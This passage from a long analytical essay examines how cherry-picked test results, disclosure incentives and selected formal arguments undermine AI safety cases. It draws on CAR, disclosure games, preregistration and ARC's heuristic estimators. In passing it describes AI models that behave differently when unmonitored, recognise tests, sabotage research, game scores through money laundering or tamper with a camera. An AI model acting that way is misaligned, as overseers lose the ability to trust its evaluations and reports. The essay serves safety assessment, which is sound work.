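| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The contestant sees the same thing with all three hosts. Someone who learns only that "there is a goat behind door 3" will say that the other doors are equally likely to hide the car. This is right for the host who opens a door at random but wrong for the other two.

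Partial knowledge of the selection procedure can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the host always reveals a goat but may prefer door 3, opening it with unknown probability b when both unpicked doors have goats. If he opens door 3, switching wins with probability 1 / (1 + b), which is between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) studies problems like this, where the person updating doesn't know the reporting mechanism. A reviewer can similarly work out their confidence under every selection rule that the developer might plausibly have used. The resulting range is often too wide to help, but it does show the reviewer that their confidence depends heavily on the selection rule.

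### When a reviewer can ignore the procedure

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that strict probability reasoning requires a protocol for new information, meaning rules for what a person will learn in each circumstance. He restates the argument in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) with an old puzzle about three prisoners. Art knows that the prison will execute one of Art, Bob and Carl, each with probability 1/3. He persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard says Carl. If Art conditions only on Carl's release, his own chance of execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

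But by Art's reasoning, his chance of execution would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. He would have become more pessimistic whatever the guard said, which can't be right. He should have conditioned on the guard's naming Carl, which leaves his chance at 1/3 if the guard tosses a coin when both of the others will go free. Reviewers can check for the same mistake by asking whether every report the developer might have sent would have raised their confidence. Shafer warns that people who accept whatever information comes along, without a protocol, can be manipulated by whoever supplies it.

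In 2003 Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, worked out when the mistake is harmless. They call the set of possible facts the naive space. The sophisticated space also includes what the source would say in each case. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer only if the reports satisfy a condition called coarsening at random, or CAR. If U is the set of possibilities that a report leaves open, CAR requires that:

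P(report U | w) is the same for every possibility w in U

The usual Monty Hall host violates this condition. If the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, the car could be behind door 1 or door 2. But the host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 2. Grünwald and Halpern show that no other way of choosing doors would fix the problem. If the host always reveals a goat and sometimes opens each of doors 2 and 3, the naive answer is wrong for at least one of them.

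CAR holds if the possible reports never overlap. It also holds if the source picks a measuring instrument without regard to the facts and then reports the reading, whatever it is. In a safety case, a developer can do this by choosing a test at random or before seeing any results, then reporting the result whether the model passes or fails. A developer who runs ten tests and picks a pass to report violates CAR, because they are more likely to report a pass on test 3 if the model failed the other nine than if it passed some of them.

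A reviewer can't tell from the reports alone whether the developer selected them fairly. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof that any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random (CAR). They add that the match may require assigning zero probability to some real possibilities, so in practice background knowledge can still count against CAR. Evidence of fair selection therefore has to come from outside the reported results. The same holds when someone presents only the mathematical arguments on one side of a question.

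People constantly learn things they had no plan to learn, so Shafer accepts conditioning without a complete protocol if the choice of information isn't systematically biased. But a developer that wants to release its model is an obvious source of such bias.

### One pass out of ten

Take the regulator's test again. If the developer fixed it in advance, a pass has the likelihood ratio of about 3.2 worked out earlier.

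Now suppose that the developer ran ten independent tests and reports one pass, without mentioning the others. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. The chance that an unsafe model does is:

1 − 0.70^10 = 0.972

The ratio is therefore about 1 / 0.972, or 1.03, so the report is nearly worthless as evidence even though everything in it is true. The table shows how much the evidential value of "the model passed this test" depends on how that statement reached the reviewer.

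| How the reviewer came to hear of the pass | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed one test in advance | 3.2 | 93% |
| The developer ran two tests and reported one pass | 2.0 | 89% |
| The developer ran ten tests and reported one pass | 1.03 | 80% |
| The developer ran ten tests and reports every pass, and this was the only one | 1 to 6.5 billion | almost 0% |
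| A critic saw all ten results and reported the worst | 101,000 | over 99.99% |

The last figure is so high because the worst of the ten results can be a pass only if all ten are passes. The figure depends heavily on the tests being independent, which real tests seldom are.

Selecting a pass from just two tests weakens the evidence a lot, and so does a moderate suspicion of selection. If the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the developer fixed one test in advance or picked a pass from ten, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, and confidence reaches only 86%. An honest developer's pass is discounted too, because the reviewer can't distinguish it from a selected one.

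A regulator who treats a selected pass as if it had not been selected approves nearly every model, including 97% of the unsafe ones, and loses 0.95 units on average. A regulator who refused every model without reading any evidence would have lost nothing. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that people condition on what they have actually learned. A regulator who knew the selection rule would stay at 80% and refuse.

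### Disclosure games

A reviewer might hope that developers will reveal their bad results because silence looks suspicious. Economists have studied when this works. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) traces the central result to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981. They modelled a sender who can hide evidence but can't fake it, and who wants the audience to think well of them. In equilibrium, almost every sender discloses. Economists call this unravelling.

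Suppose a developer's safety score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the audience knows the developer has a score.

1. If nobody disclosed anything, the audience would assume the average, 60. Developers with 80 or 100 gain by disclosing.
2. Silence then means 20, 40 or 60, which average 40, so a developer with 60 discloses.
3. Silence now means 20 or 40, which average 30, so a developer with 40 discloses.
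4. Only a developer with 20 has no reason to speak, and the audience knows what its silence means.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this can fail if the audience isn't sure that the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test and can't prove it. Developers with scores of 20 or 40 now stay silent, while those with 60 or more still disclose. The audience's best estimate for a silent developer is about 51, since most silent developers never ran the test. The audience therefore gives the same estimate to a model that scored 20 and to untested models, whose average is 60.

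The expense of disclosure can have a similar effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites work from the early 1980s showing that if disclosure is expensive, senders withhold evidence that is worse than some threshold. AI developers can point to real reasons not to disclose, including trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers, so silence has an innocent explanation.

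A reviewer of a safety case should therefore draw different conclusions from different omissions. If other developers all publish scores on a well-known test and one does not, the reviewer should assume that its score was bad. The reviewer can infer almost nothing from silence about a private test, because they don't know that the test exists. A developer can also understate how much testing it did. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives a financial example, in which an investor can't tell how long a trader traded privately before going public, so the trader can present a short record that leaves out earlier, worse returns.

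A developer could also delay disclosing a failure until it can say that the failure belonged to an earlier version. In the model of *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a sender with dated evidence behaves similarly, revealing bad news only once it is too old to lower the audience's view of the present. A reviewer should therefore ask for the date the developer found each problem as well as the date of the fix.

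AI companies have already selected evidence in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. With simulations and a live trial, they showed that choosing the best of several versions raises the published score. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Selective publication would work equally well for a developer that wanted low scores to show that its model can't hack.

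Theory suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to give the regulator a full list of the tests that a developer ran. Missing results are then conspicuous, and the original argument for disclosure applies again. This works only if the regulator is willing to assume the worst about any gap and developers cannot fake what they disclose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that disclosure is often incomplete in real markets, and that mandatory disclosure and outside verification have helped only partially. A developer could also avoid running tests that might go badly, so the regulator has to require certain tests as well as a list.

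### Selection without intent

Evidence can end up selected even when nobody hides anything. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the aim is to show that a system is safe. Confirmation bias might then lead the writers to test for hacking ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. Their checklist gives the example of a team that notices its chosen task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

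Critics of safety cases have complained about this for years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among safety engineer Nancy Leveson's objections to the method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against several objections but accept this one as credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

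Stopping when the results look good is another route. Imagine a team that tests a model and sees it fail, blames the test setup, adjusts it, sees another failure, adjusts it again, and then gets a pass. The team reports the pass, which looks like evidence with a ratio of 3.2. The full sequence of two failures and a pass has a ratio of:

(0.05 / 0.70)² × (0.95 / 0.30) = 0.016

That would lower confidence from 80% to 6%. The harm comes from dropping the failures. Stopping after a pass does no harm in itself, because the ratio for the full sequence is the same whatever made the team stop. Dropping a failure is correct when the setup really was broken. But a team that looks for faults only after bad results will find more reasons to drop failures than to drop passes, even if every reason is true.

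Weak elicitation, a poor effort to draw out what a model can do, probably matters most for inability arguments. Each combination of prompt, tools and number of attempts is in effect a separate test, and a developer who stops at the first low score has selected that test for its result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5% of the time on a set of exercises in exploiting a common software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and got 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

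Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collects similar cases. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the outside evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show that large gaps happen, but not how often.

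A model may succeed at a task largely because it had many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a working exploit.

Selection therefore affects alarming results much less than reassuring ones. If an evaluator tries 500 prompts and one yields a working exploit, the model can write that exploit, and the 499 failures don't change this. Barnett and Thiergart say that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They overstate the second point a little, because a thorough and varied search that finds nothing is some evidence that the model lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluators searched, which a report that gives only the final score doesn't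 show.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after discovering that many of their findings didn't replicate. In a 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selection would produce this pattern, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

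Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI need it even more, because rerunning one takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist has to recruit more people. To demonstrate the danger, Vaccaro tested whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number shown first, a human bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three different models that agreed and present this as a robustness check. A developer could do the same with three apparently diverse safety tests.

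Researchers have used preregistration in at least one recent AI evaluation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a pilot on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations for each. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their protocol and the rules for which future models would be eligible. They later ran the protocol on the six eligible models that came out. The researchers couldn't have seen the results before registering, because the models didn't exist yet. Even so, they treated only the first of the six as a strict test and the rest as exploratory.

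A developer could copy this by registering its tests before it finishes training a model. The plan would have to specify the elicitation method, the number of attempts, the grounds for discarding a run, and the result that would make the developer give up its claim. This last item is often missing. Stein-Perlman notes that an OpenAI system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and that the company concluded the system wasn't dangerous without saying what score would have indicated danger. A developer who sets the pass mark after seeing the score can choose an interpretation that supports its claim, even if it reports all the data.

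Reporting standards have started to include this. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those results in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further, calling for a publicly verifiable plan, written before anyone built the test, with criteria for including or excluding tasks.

Preregistration has gaps. A developer can register twenty tests and publish the results of only three, so somebody has to check the registry for missing results. A developer can also experiment first and register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried. A published test may also end up in the training data, which is a reason to lodge the details with an outsider and publish only a timestamp.

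The most serious objection is that evaluators need to follow up surprises they didn't plan for. They still can, as long as they label the extra work as exploratory. Because selection affects evidence of safety and evidence of danger so differently, a reviewer should take an unplanned discovery of danger seriously and give little weight to an unplanned reassurance.

### Complete logs and outside testers

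A complete log lists every run, including the abandoned ones. Evaluators can then improvise, because the reviewer can see everything they tried. In the ten-test example, a log with eight passes has a likelihood ratio of about 52 and raises confidence from 80% to 99.5%. Seven passes give a ratio of 1.2, and six give 0.026, which lowers confidence to about 10%. A reviewer who saw only one selected pass could not tell these three results apart.

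Vaccaro's anchoring experiment reports the whole range of results. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. McCaslin and colleagues ask for less. Their standard covers the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions for the tests a developer reports, but a developer could comply without mentioning tests it left out.

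A log is convincing only if the developer can't edit it, so the testing software should write it automatically and an outsider should hold a copy. The log will still omit any informal conversations a researcher had with the model before deciding what to test. It will also be far too long for a board to read, and whoever summarises it will again be selecting what the board sees. A reviewer can draw a random sample of runs and check whether the summary describes them fairly.

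Letting outsiders choose the tests addresses the problem more directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of external reviewers, says outside review should counter both confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. The comparison works only if both sides can see the evidence. A critic who sees only the results the developer chose can challenge the reasoning but can't find the nine missing tests.

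A critic's bias is useful if the critic has proper access, because a pass on a test chosen in the hope of a failure is stronger evidence than a pass on one the developer chose. But outsiders usually have less time with the model and know less about how to get the best out of it, which again makes low scores more likely. They may also want the developer to invite them back. A sensible compromise is for the developer to supply its best elicitation methods and for the outsider to draw tests at random from a large pool after the developer has finished changing the model. The developer then can't prepare for the particular tests drawn, and the random draw satisfies the CAR condition as long as the outsider reports every result.

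## Formal arguments that fall short of proof

If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the conclusion is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts they discarded first. A reviewer who has checked the steps doesn't need to ask why the author chose this proof over another.

Safety claims about AI systems rarely come with proofs. Assurance 2.0 makes every step above the evidence deductive, but the evidence can still mislead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop formal arguments that fall between a proof and a test score. A computer could process them, but they would give only a best guess. ARC's method requires an explicit list of everything an estimate takes as given. Even so, an estimate based entirely on proven facts can be worse than a naive guess if someone has cherry-picked the facts.

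### The limits of proof

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small neural network on a simple task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the tightest bound but takes a very long time. Another is trivial and shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate. The proofs between these two are shorter than the exhaustive one but give weaker guarantees.

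ARC doubts that proofs can work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interactions between parts of the network, including interactions that have little to do with its behaviour, and these allowances add up. When ARC estimated the interactions in the same small network instead, its figures were much closer to the true accuracy, but they were not guaranteed.

### Heuristic estimators

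Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed a heuristic estimator. This is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of formal arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker stays neutral until it receives a complete proof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, which can change when someone adds an argument. ARC now writes the estimate as:

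G(Y | Π)

A heuristic estimator G estimates a quantity Y from a set of arguments Π. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes Π as a state of knowledge, a formal description of all the facts that the estimate takes into account. Π therefore covers both the direct evidence E and the background K of a safety case. The only other background is whatever default assumptions the designers build into G.

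The main default is the presumption of independence. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to a large N are prime. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were independent, about 1 in (ln N)² numbers would start a pair. They aren't quite independent, since x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Correcting for this and similar dependencies raises the estimate by about 30%.

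The same reasoning fails completely when applied to x and x + 1, where it gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many neighbouring numbers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of an argument that nobody had noticed. An assessor who reports a figure like this as their confidence leaves out every defeater they haven't thought of.

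### A sum of twenty digits

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues illustrate the method with the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point. Before anyone calculates a digit, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5:

G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90

The square root of 101 is 10.049875..., so the first digit is 5. A proof of this changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once the estimator has proofs of all twenty digits, it gives the true total, 78.

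The first proof moved the estimate slightly away from the truth, even though it was correct and nobody had chosen it to mislead. This sometimes happens by chance, but someone who selects the proofs can do far more damage. Suppose an advocate of a high total proves only the nine digits that are 5 or more, which add up to 60. The other eleven stay at their default:

60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5

An advocate of a low total could instead prove only the eleven digits that are 4 or less, which add up to 18:

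18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5

Both estimates are worse than the naive 90, although every proof behind them is valid. A reader who knows the rule for selecting digits can make a much better estimate. If the first advocate has shown every digit of 5 or more, the missing digits are all between 0 and 4 and should average about 2.

| What the reader knows | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No digits | 90 | 12 |
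| The nine high digits | 109.5 | 31.5 |
| The nine high digits and the selection rule | 82 | 4 |
| The eleven low digits | 58.5 | 19.5 |
| The eleven low digits and the selection rule | 81 | 3 |
| All twenty digits | 78 | 0 |

Treating the nine high digits as a fair sample and scaling them up to twenty gives about 133, an even worse estimate than 109.5. ARC's estimator avoids this error because it does not rely on unseen digits resembling the seen ones. Safety tests nearly always rely on unseen cases resembling the tested ones, so selection can distort their results more.

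### What a good estimator would do

ARC's researchers have proposed several conditions that an estimator should meet. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, which is what allowed the digits to be added one at a time. For any constants a and b:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π)

Respect for proofs means that anyone who can prove that Y is at least zero can add an argument to Π that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever else Π contains. With suitable proofs, no selection of digits could push the estimated total outside the range from 0 to 180.

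Iterated estimation means that the estimator can't predict which way more arguments will move it. If Π′ is part of a larger set Π, then:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

Before the proof about 101 is considered, for example, the best guess of the later estimate is still 90. If the proof were expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

Error orthogonality extends this to the link between an error and other estimates. For any quantity X, and any Π₁ and Π₂ that are parts of Π:

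G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

The first bracket is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition means that no estimate based on arguments already in Π should help to predict that error. If high estimates of X tended to accompany underestimates of Y, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by using its estimate of X. An assessor can apply the same idea informally. If safety scores prove too optimistic whenever models show signs of recognising a test, the assessor should already have adjusted for those signs.

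Iterated estimation applies only when the set of arguments is fixed in advance, so it fails if an advocate looks at the digits before choosing which ones to prove. A reader who knows that the advocate will prove only digits of 5 or more can expect about ten of them, averaging 7, and can predict that the estimate will rise from 90 to about 115. The estimate doesn't account for how the advocate chose the digits. The prisoner Art made the same mistake about how the guard chose a name, and so became more pessimistic whichever name the guard gave.

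In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all their conditions, which included linearity and respect for proofs. Their best candidate assumes that any correlation nobody has mentioned is zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero makes the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² equal to 6 − 7.2, or −1.2, which is impossible for a square. If X closely follows Y and Y closely follows Z, then X and Z can't be uncorrelated. An assumption that fills a gap in the evidence therefore has to be consistent with the evidence already available.

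### Why simple fixes for cherry-picking fail

Asking for more arguments may not correct for selective ones, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu show in an appendix on cherry-picking. In a sum of 10,000 terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will usually be within 200 of zero, but an advocate who shows only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 5,000. The estimate moves back toward zero only after someone shows a large share of the negative terms. For some infinite sums, the total is finite but the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so an advocate can always push the estimate higher and it never has to settle.

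Letting both sides speak doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 300 terms are +2 and 600 are −1, so the true total is zero. Two opponents take turns, each revealing one term that favours its side. After 200 turns each, the estimate is 400 − 200, or +200, because equal time favours the side with fewer but stronger points. Barrett and colleagues compare outside review of a safety case to a trial, but giving the prosecution as much time as the defence doesn't guarantee a fair result.

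A third way to limit the damage is to prove that the quantity lies within some range, but the estimate may still never settle. Christiano, Neyman and Xu construct an example in which the quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but the two sides can move its estimate back and forth between almost −1 and almost 1 forever.

They conclude that a reader needs to know how someone selected the arguments, and has to treat the selection as evidence too. For example, if an advocate searched hard for the argument that would raise an estimate most and found only a weak one, a strong one may not exist. A heuristic estimator can't make this inference because it receives no information about the search. Reviewers of test results have the same problem when they don't know the reporting procedure.

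Christiano, Neyman and Xu think the problem may be limited to "poorly behaved" quantities. In their examples, large positive and negative parts nearly cancel, so showing only one part is very misleading. A safety decision that depends on many small considerations in each direction shares some of this structure, and is much more vulnerable to the problem than one that depends on a single well-established fact, such as whether a system has any connection to the outside world.

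### Surprise accounting

An advocate's selection is often a long list of facts with no pattern. ARC has proposed a measure of the quality of an explanation, called surprise accounting, that counts against such lists:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". The inputs have 256 possible combinations, so without an explanation, its constant output is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits.

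The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Describing this pattern takes another 22 bits but eliminates the remaining surprise, because "A or not A" is always true, so the total falls to 23 bits.

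Christiano, Hilton and colleagues suggest using this measure to search for good arguments. They acknowledge that it wouldn't stop an estimator from giving a bad answer when the arguments are cherry-picked. In the example of the twenty digits, neither advocate's list has a pattern, so neither explains much. But the complete and honest list has no pattern either, and being complete doesn't raise its score on the measure.

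The score also depends on a reference class. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If all 16 possible gates with two inputs were equally likely, identifying the gate would take 4 bits. Someone has to decide which other circuits the designer might have built, just as a developer has to decide which earlier models resemble the new one.

### Combining arguments that overlap

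Even two honest arguments can be hard to combine if they overlap. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ran into this problem while looking for a more practical test of an estimator, G. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are awkward to use because they require G to estimate its own output. A designer could also satisfy iterated estimation by programming G to recognise such questions and return the required answer. They therefore tried a substitute called accuracy, under which G's errors over a chosen range of problems should average zero and be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates it combines.

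Their first test problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated quantities that follow bell curves. The exact answer is a sum over every way of arranging the quantities in pairs, and each argument adds up some of those arrangements. Weighting two arguments correctly requires counting the arrangements they share. The researchers proved that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They conjectured that no fast method could combine the arguments with perfect accuracy.

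Approximate weights are easier to find. The estimator can draw random arrangements from one argument and check how many also appear in the other, but this can become extremely slow when the arguments are nearly identical.

The second problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The researchers combined estimates based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of all entries. The weights that met their accuracy condition sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries, even though the permanent of such a matrix cannot be negative. A more natural formula avoided this but failed the accuracy condition.

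The researchers concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute, but had no satisfactory alternative. They suggest its greatest limitation may be that someone has to make a seemingly arbitrary choice of the range of problems over which the errors average out. This is the reference class problem again, here with exact facts. A safety case has far fewer arguments to combine than these sums have terms, so the proof of hardness doesn't apply to it directly. But if there is no agreed formula for combining overlapping arguments even in mathematics, a formula for confidence in a safety case can't replace judgement about how the evidence overlaps.

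### What ARC wants the estimates for

Ordinary testing takes many runs to find a rare failure, so ARC hopes to estimate the probability of failure from the structure of the network instead. Let M be the model and C a second network that returns 1 if M's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Y is the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x, and Π is an explanation of how M and C work. The estimate could be useful even if M had never produced a catastrophic output in a test.

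ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI financial assistant scored well in training because it made good investments, and Π explains this. If the assistant then scores well on a new task where G(Y | Π) predicts a bad score, it may have earned its score in some other way, such as through a money-laundering scheme that the scoring system didn't catch.

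A reviewer might be unable to read such an explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm, rather than a person, would have to use it. Reviewers of a safety case based on one would therefore have to trust the estimator and the process that produced Π. If a developer generated many explanations and submitted only the most reassuring, reviewers could not discover this by reading it.

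The method isn't ready for real safety cases. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports estimates that clearly beat random sampling, but only for networks with random weights. Training adds structure to a network, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC's researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe that structure to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

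### Which facts can go unexplained

ARC has to decide which facts an explanation can take as given. David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025, thinks this is where the project is most likely to fail. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains how a man with that name became president, so an explanation of this output has to accept the pairing as a fact about the training data. ARC's researchers call such facts empirical regularities.

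But "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a regularity testers could observe. If it can also be left unexplained, Π contains the conclusion the safety argument was supposed to establish. Matolcsi could not find a clear line between the two cases.

Requiring deeper explanations could also exhaust the available compute before the search reaches the parts of the model that matter for deception. For example, a model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any theory that connects them. A program searching for the best explanation might get no further than rediscovering the theory of gravity.

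Explanations that refer to goals are also risky. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows that the diamond is still there. One explanation is that the system is competent and has the goal of making the camera show a diamond. This explanation is equally true whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the camera.

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC had changed its approach. ARC had previously been willing to leave some facts about computation unexplained, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agrees this was worrying, because "the model tells the truth" could have been added to Π in the same way. Under the new rule, an explanation can assume only facts about the distribution of inputs, which researchers learn from data, and must account for everything the model does with those inputs.

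ARC also prefers simple facts about the inputs, such as "Obama" following "Barack". One could disguise a model's good behaviour as a fact about the data, for example by supposing that someone removed every input on which this particular model would have misbehaved. But stating that supposition requires describing the model, so it is about as complicated as the model.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason to treat evidence about the model differently from evidence about the rest of the world. Training has adjusted the model's parameters to make it look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, but nothing has adjusted the rest of the world in that way. Researchers can therefore estimate from a sample how often users ask for homework help, but they can't safely assume that a model will keep behaving well because it did so in a sample.

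This rule settles Matolcsi's example. Good behaviour is something the model does, so it needs an explanation, however regular it is. An earlier model's clean record needs an explanation for the same reason.

The boundary is less clear in real use. In a long conversation, much of the input at each step is the model's own earlier output. Attackers study a model and adapt their prompts to its weaknesses, so past prompts may be a poor guide to future ones. Other AI systems also supply inputs, and they may have learned to deceive during training. In all these cases, the reason for trusting a sample of the world is weaker.

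Preferring simple background facts doesn't ensure that they are true. "Nobody asks this model for help with a weapon" is simple and may fit every prompt in a small sample even if it is false. Christiano argues that researchers need to learn only as much about the environment as the model could have learned from the same data. That much knowledge seems adequate for explaining what the model learned in training, but a rare request that never appeared in the data could still cause a catastrophe.

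Even a perfect explanation of the model would not settle how often it misbehaves, because that also depends on its inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation shows that the model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs that show no sign of monitoring and on none of the others. If 99% of inputs show signs of monitoring, the overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.01%. If only 10% do, the rate is 0.9%, 90 times as high.

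Christiano's rule therefore answers the question of principle well, but Matolcsi's doubts about whether ARC can carry out the plan remain. ARC has done little work on real data so far, and Christiano wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first. The distinction is still useful without an estimator. A developer can treat facts about users and the setting as background if it has evidence for them, but it can't assume that the model behaves well, because that is what the safety case is supposed to show.

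### Debate between AI systems

Another way to deal with selected arguments is to train AI systems to challenge each other's arguments. In a debate, two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The judge sees only what the debaters choose to present. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to base a safety case on this training.

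The example with equal turns does not rule out debate, because the debaters in it only listed true facts for someone else to add up. In the kind of debate that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues discuss, a debater has to defend an answer to the whole question, and the debate can narrow to a single disputed part.

The twenty digits show how this helps. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that they add up to 110. When asked to split the total, Alice gives 60 for the first ten digits and 50 for the last ten. The first ten actually add up to 37, so the opposing system, Bob, disputes the 60. Alice then has to split the 60, and after a few rounds the judge can settle the dispute by checking one digit. Leaving out the low digits no longer helps Alice, because if the total is wrong, at least one of the parts that add up to it must also be wrong.

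This works only if Bob can find the false part, and an obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore rely on a version of debate in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them. They believe this version avoids the problem, provided that small changes in those probabilities don't change the answer much. If they do, the method returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

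The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a stated limit.
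4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

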